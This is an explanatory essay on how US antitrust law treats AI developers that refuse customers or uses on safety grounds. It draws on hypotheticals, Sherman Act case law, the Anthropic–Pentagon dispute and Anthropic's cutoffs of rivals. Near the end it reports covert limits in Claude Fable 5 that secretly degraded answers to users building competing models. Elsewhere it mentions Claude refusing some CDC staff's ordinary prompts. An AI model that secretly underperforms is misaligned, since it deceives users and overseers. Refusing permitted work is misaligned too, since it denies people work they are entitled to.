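# Antitrust law and AI developers that refuse customers or uses on safety grounds

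## How US antitrust law treats a refusal to sell

Antitrust law, which most of the world calls competition law, bars businesses from suppressing competition. It matters to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because they do not sell to everyone or for every purpose. These frontier developers publish acceptable-use policies, the contract terms that list what customers may not do with a model, and they sometimes turn a customer away entirely. Lawyers call a decision not to supply a customer, or not to supply it for a given use, a refusal to deal. AI developers commonly give safety as their reason. In the United States, whether a refusal is lawful depends much less on the reason than on how many companies made the decision and how much of the market they hold.

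Three hypothetical refusals by Alder, a frontier developer that competes with Birch and Cedar, show why. In the first, Alder decides by itself to ban the use of its model for research on live viruses, and writes the ban into its acceptable-use policy. In the second, Alder's chief executive calls the heads of Birch and Cedar before writing the ban, and all three promise to adopt it. In the third, Alder bans no use but cuts off one customer, a start-up called Dogwood, which has been buying access to Alder's model while building a rival model.

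Alder's unilateral ban raises almost no antitrust question, since a company acting alone may generally choose its customers. The telephone call raises the question of whether competitors have made an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade. Cutting off Dogwood raises the question of whether Alder has a monopoly and is using the refusal to keep it.

### Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 covers agreements, and section 2 covers monopolies. Section 1 outlaws any contract or conspiracy that restrains trade between the states or with other countries. Taken literally, that would cover nearly all commerce, because every contract restrains someone, so courts have read it more narrowly since 1911. In *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018), a case about credit-card contracts, the U.S. Supreme Court restated the settled reading that section 1 outlaws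 only unreasonable restraints.

Section 2 can apply without any agreement between companies. It forbids monopolising a market or attempting to, and the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025) divides monopolisation into two elements. The company must have monopoly power, and it must engage in exclusionary conduct, which means shutting out rivals by means other than a better product or sharper business sense. Refusing to supply rivals with an essential input can draw a challenge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, tells businesses that it is lawful to have a monopoly and to charge high prices, and that courts examine closely whether a practice has a legitimate business justification. Even a dominant Alder might therefore lawfully cut Dogwood off if its reason were good enough.

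A company that acts alone and has no monopoly in sight falls outside section 2, and unless it has agreed something with somebody it falls outside section 1 as well. The Supreme Court left that gap on purpose. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) it accepted that one firm's conduct can have the same economic effect as an agreement between two, and still left the single firm alone unless it threatened to monopolise. Its worry, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly* repeats, was that wider scrutiny would discourage "the competitive enthusiasm that the antitrust laws seek to promote". (The department withdrew that report in 2009, a year after publishing it, but its survey of the case law is still handy.)

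There is also a commercial reason to treat a company's own refusal differently from an agreement among competitors. If Alder alone bans virus research, a vaccine maker can buy from Birch, which has every incentive to sell. Alder loses sales, and if its ban is too broad, those losses will make that obvious. If Alder and Birch agree to the same ban, the vaccine maker has nowhere else to buy and Alder loses no sales to Birch. The FTC makes the same distinction. Any company may refuse on its own to do business with another, but an agreement among competitors to refuse may be an illegal boycott, especially if the group has market power.

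In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer who works on AI and competition policy, examines Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal that developers pause work on models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities. He sees little antitrust concern if each developer pauses by its own choice, under public pressure but with no commitment to the others. He sees considerable risk if the developers sign a contract to pause together, because competitors would be agreeing to limit research and supply.

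In a version in between, each developer signs a separate agreement with the same outside auditor and promises to pause whenever the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed. The developers sign nothing with each other, but one company's failed test would still stop another's output, so Felstead thinks the arrangement may work like a joint restriction. He thinks an independent auditor applying objective tests would help the developers argue for lenient treatment but would not guarantee that they avoid antitrust liability.

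A promise by one company can also become an agreement later. In its charter, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing alone, but assisting a rival presumably requires the rival's consent. Nobody has acted on the clause, but if OpenAI did, section 1 could apply to the resulting arrangement.

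### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once an agreement is proved in a section 1 case, the court still has to decide whether the restraint is unreasonable. It has two main ways of doing so.

A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means illegal regardless of their effects or the reasons for them. In *American Express* the Supreme Court described these as restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", and added that typically only horizontal restraints, agreements between competitors, qualify. Price fixing is the standard example. Once the plaintiff proves such an agreement, it is no defense that the defendants meant well or that their prices were fair.

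The per se rule also usually applies to agreements among competitors to restrict output, which is why it is such a threat to AI developers. Three companies that promise not to sell a capability appear to have agreed to produce less. But Felstead cites the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on college football broadcasts, which allows judges not to apply the rule where they have little experience with the kind of arrangement, or where the product could not exist without cooperation, as when a football league agrees on the size of the field. Alder, Birch and Cedar could reasonably argue that courts have little experience with joint bans on virus research. It would be much harder for them to argue that AI models could not exist without such a ban.

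Courts judge every other agreement under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. The burden then shifts to the defendants to show a procompetitive rationale, meaning a reason why the restraint improves competition or the product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could reasonably achieve the same benefit by less anticompetitive means.

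In a milder version of the telephone call, also invented, Alder, Birch and Cedar agree that none of them will sell access for virus research until one outside laboratory has checked the customer's safety procedures. A vaccine maker sues and proves that checks take four months, that sales of such access have fallen by a third and that the price has risen by 20%. These effects are substantial, so the developers have to justify the agreement. They show that one shared check costs less than three separate ones and makes switching easier, because a customer who passes can buy from any of the three the same afternoon. The court accepts this as a procompetitive rationale. The vaccine maker then points out that the laboratory could send its findings to all three companies and leave each free to decide whom to supply and when. Customers would still have the cheaper check and easier switching, without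 the joint refusal. If the court agrees, the developers lose. If the vaccine maker had proved neither the fall in sales nor the higher price, it would have lost at the start, and the developers would not have had to justify the agreement.

*American Express* itself ended that way. The company's contracts forbade shops to nudge customers towards cheaper cards, and the federal government and several states argued that this pushed up the fees that shops paid. The Court held that they had looked at only half the market, since a card network serves cardholders as well as shops, and higher fees from shops helped to pay for cardholders' rewards. The number of card transactions had also grown by 30% between 2008 and 2013. The plaintiffs had not shown harm to competition, so they lost at the first step.

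Like the card contracts, an acceptable-use policy is a vertical restraint, an agreement between companies at different levels of a trade. Alder adopted its ban alone, but the ban is part of its contracts with customers, so a plaintiff could try to challenge it under section 1 even without any telephone call. The claim would be unlikely to succeed against a modest seller. The Court explained that vertical restraints often pose no risk to competition unless the company imposing them has market power, and that judges cannot assess market power without first defining the market. Courts treat agreements among competitors more strictly. When dentists agreed not to send X-rays to insurance companies, the Court condemned the agreement without defining the market precisely.

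### How large is too large

Market power is the ability to raise prices profitably by cutting output. A little of it is common. The Justice Department gives the example of a dry cleaner whose customers will pay slightly more to avoid walking another block. Section 2 requires monopoly power, which is a high and lasting degree of market power. The Supreme Court defines monopoly power as the power to control prices or exclude competition.

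No agreed market share establishes market power under section 1, but about 30% is a rough guide to where doubt begins. In *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a hospital that drew 30% of local patients did not have enough market power to make a package deal illegal per se. Courts typically infer monopoly power from a share of 60% or more if newcomers also face substantial barriers, according to the Congressional Research Service. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp reviewed the decisions and found that many judges require a higher share. The following list draws on Hovenkamp's *The Enigmas of Monopoly Power* (2025) and the Justice Department's report. The circuits in it are the regional federal courts of appeals.

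| Court | Market share | Monopoly power? |
|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit, *Alcoa* (1945) | 33%; 60–64%; 90% | No; doubtful; yes |
| Second Circuit, *Broadway Delivery* | 50–70%; above 70% | Occasionally; strong evidence |
| Third Circuit | 55%; 75–80% | Not without other evidence; yes |
| Fifth Circuit | Below 70% | Rarely |
| Tenth Circuit | 70–80% | The usual minimum |
| Eleventh Circuit | 50% or less | No |
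| District court, *Meta* (2025) | Under 54% and falling | No |

A company's market share depends on how the market is defined. Du Pont once made over 70% of the cellophane in the United States, but the Supreme Court defined the market as flexible packaging, of which cellophane made up less than 20%. Critics have attacked that choice ever since. They argue that a monopolist raises its price until buyers start turning to substitutes, so if some buyers are switching at the current price, that may show only that the monopolist has already raised it. The definition mattered less in the government's case against Microsoft, because the company's share was more than 90% if the market excluded Apple's operating system and more than 80% if it included it.

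For AI models, how the market is defined could easily decide the case. Alder might make 30% of all sales of frontier models, but 75% of sales of models good enough to plan a laboratory experiment on viruses. No court in the table would find monopoly power in the wider market, but most of them probably would in the narrower one. The usual test is whether a single company selling everything in the proposed group could profitably impose a small but lasting price rise. The narrow market passes if vaccine makers would accept the increase, and fails if they would switch to a general model and do more of the planning themselves. Dogwood's lawyers would argue for the narrow market, and Alder's for the widest they could find.

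A high market share does not always mean market power. Hovenkamp stresses that a company cannot raise the market price by selling less if its rivals can promptly sell more, and that digital rivals usually can, because an additional user costs them almost nothing. This is less true of language models than of social networks, because every answer uses computing time. A plaintiff might therefore be able to prove that Birch and Cedar had no spare capacity to take on the customers Alder refused. However, the Justice Department observed in its report that, where technology changes rapidly, a large share today may be consistent with strong competition over time. Economists disagree about where AI is heading. Felstead mentions a study by the research organisation RAND which found that the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, has features of a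 natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. He also notes that others dispute how concentrated the industry is.

Monopoly power is harder to establish when a market has three strong sellers of similar size, because none of them may reach 50%. Some courts have allowed plaintiffs to prove it directly, from high prices and profits. In US Airways' suit against the ticket-booking network Sabre, a court let the claim proceed on a share of 49 to 52%, despite the objection that three firms would then count as monopolists in one market. Hovenkamp thinks this is plainly wrong. He argues that a monopolist is a company that dominates its market alone, and that courts should dismiss any claim against a company with less than half. If judges follow him, section 2 will seldom apply to a frontier developer that is merely one of three equals. Courts can, however, combine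 the shares of companies that conspire. The Supreme Court did so in 1946, when it upheld the convictions of three tobacco companies for conspiring to monopolise and accepted a combined share of just over two thirds as sufficient.

### Who can sue, and what it costs

Four kinds of plaintiff can bring an antitrust case. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act through civil and criminal cases. The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition". The Supreme Court has read that phrase to include everything the Sherman Act forbids, along with certain practices that violate only its spirit, so the FTC can in principle challenge conduct that the Justice Department cannot. It may hold a hearing before an administrative law judge and order a company to stop. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their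 own states' antitrust laws. Private businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC, although they cannot sue under the FTC Act. They filed 844 cases in federal courts in 2014, and the FTC says the annual number in that period ranged from under 500 to over 1,300.

The U.S. Code's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2011) sets the maximum criminal penalty at $100 million for a corporation, and at $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. Section 1 carries the same maximum. Few people face these penalties. TRAC's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*, part of a research project that tracks federal prosecutions, lists only nine prosecutions under section 1 between October 2025 and May 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The Antitrust Laws* names the agreements among competitors that count as crimes: fixing prices or wages, rigging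 bids, and dividing up customers, workers or markets. A joint refusal to serve virus researchers is not on that list. But the department's *Antitrust Statutes*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, reserves criminal charges for "naked" or per se violations generally, and an agreement to restrict output can be one of those. Alder's chief executive would probably not go to prison for the telephone call, but making it would still be unwise.

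Private damages are the more realistic danger. A plaintiff who wins can collect three times its loss and obtain a court order against the conduct. Where many people have each lost a little, lawyers can combine their claims in a class action. The members of a conspiracy are jointly liable, so the plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one of them. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a defendant who has paid everything has no right under federal antitrust law to make the others contribute.

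Suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar agree to hold back a better model for six months, and that together they have 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month. Over the six months the subscribers pay $1.2 billion. If a court finds that the agreement cost them 5% of the value of their subscriptions, the loss is $60 million, and trebling makes it $180 million. Each subscriber has lost $6, too little to justify hiring a lawyer, so such a case would come as a class action. Cedar is liable for all $180 million even if it has only a tenth of the subscribers. Suppose Alder and Birch settle early for $10 million each. Courts subtract settlements after trebling, so Cedar would go to trial alone with $160 million at stake.

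## Anthropic and the Pentagon: one developer limits how its model is used

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the U.S. Department of Defense use its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. This was much like the hypothetical developer Alder's decision, made on its own, to ban virus research. The Pentagon stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, on constitutional and administrative grounds. Neither lawsuit is an antitrust case, because antitrust law gave even a customer as powerful as the Pentagon no right to buy Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

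### How the dispute began

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were in place when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

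That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

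On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department). He also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of its models. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced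 its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

Hegseth made the designation under two statutes, and courts have ruled differently on each. On August 27 Judge Lin struck down the first designation, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked the president's ban and the order to contractors. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals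 court on October 13 to rehear the case, and lists it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Why the Pentagon had no antitrust claim

In 1955 Congress gave the federal government the right to sue under the antitrust laws as an injured buyer, and since 1990 the government has been able to collect triple damages like other plaintiffs. So the Pentagon could have sued over Anthropic's terms if those terms had broken the Sherman Act.

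The Pentagon would have struggled to show that Anthropic's two limits broke antitrust law. Anthropic set them without any agreement with a rival, so there was no joint refusal to challenge under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Section 2 requires monopoly power, and Hegseth had told Anthropic's representatives that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon supported his claim. Hegseth also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which a lawyer for the Pentagon might have cited as evidence that Claude was hard to replace. But a company can have the best product in a market without having monopoly power. Anthropic's refusal also sent a large customer to its competitors, which a company trying to shut them out does not usually do.

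The freedom to refuse customers goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Colgate & Co* (1919). Colgate told wholesalers and retailers what prices to charge and stopped supplying those who charged less. Federal prosecutors indicted it under the Sherman Act, but the trial judge threw the indictment out. When the government appealed, the justices had to accept the trial judge's reading of the indictment, which was that it alleged no agreement binding dealers to Colgate's prices. On that reading, Colgate had only announced its terms and refused to sell to those who ignored them. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid this.

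The holding covers only manufacturers that do not intend to create or maintain a monopoly and whose business is private. Railways and telephone companies are not private in that sense, because they have long had a legal duty to serve the public under the statutes and common law on carriers. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act rested on the same idea, that a duty to supply has to come from some law other than the Sherman Act.

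Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court, but he accepts that a company may refuse to sell to it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Judge Lin for discounting what the military must be able to demand from an important AI supplier, but wrote: "A company may criticize the government and decline its business." He objects to a company remaining a supplier while keeping control over lawful military uses. This is an argument about what the government should buy, and the government won a version of that argument in September.

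### What goes beyond announcing and refusing

*Colgate* protects less than it seems to. In *United States v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1960), the Supreme Court considered a drug company that also wanted to keep up its retail prices. Drugstores in Washington and Richmond were selling its products below its suggested minimum prices. Parke, Davis could have just stopped supplying those stores, but it also told its wholesalers that it would cut them off if they supplied the discounters, and the wholesalers complied. It then approached the retailers. When one was willing to stop advertising cut prices, the company used that to persuade the others to do the same.

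The Court held that Parke, Davis had put together an illegal combination. The company went beyond announcing a policy and refusing to deal when it enlisted wholesalers to police the retailers and carried assurances from one retailer to the next. The result in stores might have been the same if every retailer had quietly followed an announced policy, but the legal difference lay in how the company achieved it. Some lawyers have never thought this distinction very sensible, because it gives a manufacturer a reason to cut off a dealer without a word when a conversation might have settled the matter.

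Anthropic could not have kept within *Colgate*. Under a *Colgate* policy, the seller announces its terms and the buyer complies or goes without, and neither promises anything. Anthropic and the Pentagon instead exchanged drafts of contract language for three months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, said the company had proposed that the military phone for permission whenever it needed an exception, which he described as an approval role in operations. Anthropic replied that its exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that it had never sought a part in operational decisions. Under either account, the result of such a negotiation is an agreement, not a unilateral policy of the kind *Colgate* covers.

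### A usage policy is a contract

The acceptable-use policies that ordinary customers accept when they sign up are also agreements that section 1 covers. Anthropic's policy, as the company described it to the California court, excludes "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ruled out developing or using weapons, as well as national security and intelligence work that the company had not reviewed and approved. Google's policy for its generative models forbade dangerous and illegal activities but allowed exceptions where the benefit to the public outweighed the harm.

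A developer can also limit use without any promise from the customer, by training the model to refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Nobody at the agency had agreed to avoid those prompts, so a plaintiff challenging the refusals under section 1 would have little to point to as an agreement except the sale itself. The military version had no such safeguard against the two forbidden uses. Judge Lin found that the limits there were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model.

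The plaintiff must still show that the agreement is unreasonable, and over the last fifty years the Supreme Court has made that harder for limits that a seller places on its buyers. The turning point was *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977). Sylvania, a television maker with only 1 or 2% of national sales, tried to attract better retailers by allowing each to sell only from approved locations. Its share rose to about 5%. Continental, a San Francisco retailer, moved sets to a new shop in Sacramento without permission, lost its franchise and sued. The Court overruled its decision of ten years earlier, which had held such restrictions illegal per se, and applied the rule of reason. A location rule reduces competition between shops selling the same brand, but it may help the brand compete with others, because retailers protected from nearby discounters will spend more on selling and servicing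 the sets.

In *Leegin Creative Leather Products v. PSKS* (2007), the Court extended the same treatment to prices. Leegin, which made handbags and other accessories, stopped supplying a Texas shop that sold them at 20% off. A jury awarded the shop $1.2 million before trebling. The Court set the judgment aside by five votes to four and overturned a 1911 rule that had made minimum resale prices illegal per se. The dissenters thought the change would raise prices for shoppers. *Parke, Davis* still helps to show when a manufacturer and its dealers have made an agreement, but under federal law proving the agreement is no longer enough to win. Since *American Express*, the plaintiff usually has to prove the seller's market power as well.

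If Leegin can lawfully require a shop to charge full price, a rule against using a model to aim weapons ought to be an easier case, because it does not concern prices. The Pentagon also uses Claude itself and does not resell it, so the rule cannot reduce competition among resellers. In an older precedent from patent law, *General Talking Pictures* (1938), the Supreme Court upheld a licence that allowed a manufacturer to make patented amplifiers for home radios but not for cinemas.

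If a court did hear a rule of reason claim against Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon would first have to show substantial harm to competition. Its best argument would probably be that one capable supplier had stayed out of the market for certain kinds of military AI. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services must permit "any lawful use", so he evidently expected other suppliers to agree to that term. If the Pentagon somehow showed substantial harm, Anthropic would have to justify its limits on grounds of competition or the product.

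Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is easier to defend as a matter of product quality than its limit on domestic surveillance. Amodei argued against autonomous weapons largely because Claude could not do the job reliably. A footnote in *Sylvania* gives this argument some support. The Court remarked there that a manufacturer may have reasons other than efficient marketing to control how others sell and service its goods, because society increasingly holds manufacturers responsible for safety and quality. Amodei also made a product argument about surveillance, saying that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) noted that Anthropic also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and a court applying the rule of reason would give that argument little or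 no weight. This does not make the surveillance limit unlawful, but it means that Anthropic's safest defense is the absence of harm to competition.

### When a cloud company sells the model

Developers make many of their sales through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Pentagon got Claude this way, from platforms that had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Selling through an intermediary brings the facts closer to *Parke, Davis*. If Alder tells a cloud company to cut off any customer who breaks the virus research ban, and the company does so, Alder has enlisted a wholesaler to police the buyers.

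Alder would still be in a far better position than Parke, Davis was, because a court would now judge the arrangement under the rule of reason. The developer can defend it as the only practical way to apply the policy, since the cloud company has the account records and deals directly with the customer. In a similar exchange in the Pentagon dispute, an Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor on the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael took this as questioning whether the use was proper, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. A seller's inquiry of that kind proves little by itself. The Supreme Court held in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) that manufacturers and distributors have legitimate reasons to exchange information, and that a plaintiff needs evidence tending to exclude the possibility that they acted independently.

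A developer's limits on its resellers can still reduce some competition, however. Suppose two cloud companies sell Alder's model, and one offers vaccine makers access after its own safety check. If Alder forbids this, the vaccine makers lose a choice that competition between the two clouds gave them. Continental's customers in Sacramento lost much the same thing, and in both cases the remedy is to buy another brand. The ban is therefore harmless as long as Birch and Cedar are selling.

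The more serious complication is that some cloud companies also make models. Google sells Claude to its cloud customers and also sells its own model, Gemini. A promise by Google to apply Anthropic's rules when it resells Claude is a vertical restraint, but a promise to apply the same rules to Gemini would be an agreement between two competitors about what each will sell. A court would view that agreement as suspiciously as any other agreement among developers to adopt the same limits. A careful contract would therefore cover only the model being resold.

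### Refusing customers under Chinese control

A developer may also refuse buyers because of who owns them. Anthropic already kept its services out of China, and in September 2025 it extended the bar to Chinese-controlled companies in other countries. The bar covers any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country that Anthropic does not serve. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology group therefore lost access even if its staff and customers were all in Singapore. An Anthropic executive estimated that the change would cost the company the low hundreds of millions of dollars, the *Financial Times* reported.

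Anthropic's rule is closer to pure *Colgate* than anything in the Pentagon dispute, because Anthropic announced it, stopped selling to the customers it covered, and needed no promise from any of them. Those customers could go elsewhere, including to Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. Many of them would face another obstacle in an American court, because a 1982 statute puts most harm suffered in foreign markets beyond the reach of the Sherman Act.

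Anthropic's published reasons would still interest a plaintiff. The company gave a security reason, that Chinese law can oblige businesses to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. It also gave a competitive reason, that these businesses could use its models to improve their own through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and then compete with American and allied technology companies. Giving a competitive reason does not hurt a company without monopoly power, because such a company, acting alone, may refuse to help a competitor. If a company had 80% of the market, the same statement would be evidence of a purpose to create or maintain a monopoly, which *Colgate* does not protect.

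### If the developer were a monopolist

Suppose Alder did have monopoly power in models good enough for planning virus experiments, and still banned that use. Vaccine makers would have no comparable model to use, so the ban would hurt them far more than Anthropic's limits hurt the Pentagon. They would probably still lose a section 2 case, because a monopolist violates section 2 by excluding rivals, and the ban excludes none of Alder's rivals. Birch could win the vaccine makers as customers if it built a good enough model. Section 2 protects customers only indirectly, by keeping the way open for other sellers. The answer might be different if Alder sold its own vaccines and the ban held back competing vaccine makers, because a monopolist sometimes has duties towards its rivals.

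Alder's position would be much worse if it used its terms to keep customers from dealing with other developers. The newspaper in *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951) was the only daily in Lorain, Ohio, and reached nearly every family in the city. When a radio station opened nearby, the paper refused advertisements from local merchants who also advertised on the station. It argued that a private business may choose its customers. The Supreme Court replied that, under *Colgate*, this right holds only where there is no purpose to create or maintain a monopoly, and it upheld an order against the paper.

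An AI developer might cite safety as its reason for restricting customers' use of rival models. Alder could forbid customers to run Birch's model alongside its own, arguing that it cannot monitor misuse when a customer splits a task between two systems. The worry has some basis, since someone could ask each model for half of a dangerous procedure. A court would treat the term as exclusive dealing, a contract that stops a buyer from using competing suppliers, and would ask how much of the market it closed. The appeals court in the government's case against Microsoft put the usual threshold under section 1 at roughly 40 or 50%. If Alder has 30% of the market and customers accounting for two thirds of its sales accept the term, it closes 20% of the market to Birch and Cedar. If Alder has 75% of the market and the same share of its customers accept, the term closes 50%.

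In the second case, Alder would need to show that the term really served safety, and the customer could reply that keeping logs of both systems would work as well. Customers' freedom to leave at any time would not help Alder much. Dentsply, which had at least three quarters of American sales of artificial teeth, forbade its dealers to add competing brands. A federal appeals court held in 2005 that this policy violated section 2, even though the dealers were free to leave.

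In the Pentagon dispute, the customer imposed the nearest thing to such a condition. Hegseth ordered every company that did business with the military to stop dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. Judge Lin called this a secondary boycott and held that no statute authorized it. A private buyer with comparable power over its suppliers would have risked an antitrust suit by giving that order. But the Supreme Court held in a 2004 case about the Postal Service that the federal government is not a "person" that can be sued under the antitrust laws, so Anthropic had to rely on the Constitution and the procurement statutes.

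## Refusing rivals: Windsurf and the bans on building competing models

Anthropic gained no advantage over a rival by refusing the Pentagon's terms, because the Pentagon does not compete with it. A developer that cuts off a competitor may gain a lot, and section 2 of the Sherman Act occasionally requires a monopolist to supply its competitors. Anthropic has turned away rivals or their partners several times since 2025. It gave purely commercial reasons the first time, but in June 2026 its main stated reason was safety.

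### Windsurf

Windsurf made a tool that writes and edits software and let users choose which company's model it ran on. In April 2025 it had annual revenue of about $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan 2026) recounts that the press reported an agreed deal in early May, and that less than a month later Anthropic told Windsurf it would end the company's direct access to Claude's Sonnet models within five days. The paper also reports that some of Windsurf's users left for competing tools.

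Anthropic gave two reasons, neither about safety. A spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told a conference two days after the notice that it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan add a motive Anthropic did not mention, that it sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, another start-up bought the rest of the company, and by November Windsurf was offering Claude again.

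In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its release. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor.

The contracts already allowed this. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) quotes the terms of the three largest sellers. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Google has a similar rule for its developer services. Anthropic's commercial terms go further by forbidding customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service", not only a competing model. Read literally, this could cover Cursor, which competes with Claude Code and was one of Anthropic's best customers.

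### The June 2026 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A paragraph in the system card, a 319-page document describing the model's tests and safeguards, covered customers who use the model to develop their own frontier models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under that wording, when Anthropic's software detected such a request, for instance about designing AI chips or the systems that train large models, it would make the answer less useful without telling the user. It could rewrite the prompt or adjust the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

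Researchers were furious about Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called them "secret sabotage" and said they strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai complained that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, did not dispute Anthropic's right to filter questions about cybersecurity and biology, where it told users what it was doing, but he called the covert limits "damaging" in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

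Anthropic apologized within a day. Its *System Card* (2026), as revised on June 11, describes the replacement, which still refuses requests but no longer does so secretly. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to a weaker Claude Opus model and the user sees a notice. For software companies that connect to Claude directly, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason. In fall 2026 Anthropic was applying similar checks to Opus 5.5 as well as its Fable models, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

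The company has given three reasons for the refusal. The safety reason, given in the system card, is that Claude could speed up other developers' work on systems as dangerous as Anthropic's own, perhaps without comparable safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company also cited its terms of service to the press, calling the ban on building competing systems standard across the industry. It also cited national security, because foreign adversaries might use Claude to improve their chips.

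### When a monopolist must supply a rival

The Supreme Court has punished refusals that hurt a rival in only a few cases. In *Lorain Journal*, the newspaper turned away merchants who also advertised on the radio station. The refusal in *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973) was more direct. Otter Tail supplied electricity to 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of them decided to run their own systems, it refused to sell them power wholesale or to use its lines to deliver power they bought elsewhere. The Court held that this violated section 2. Otter Tail was already providing such services to others, and the towns had no other lines to use.

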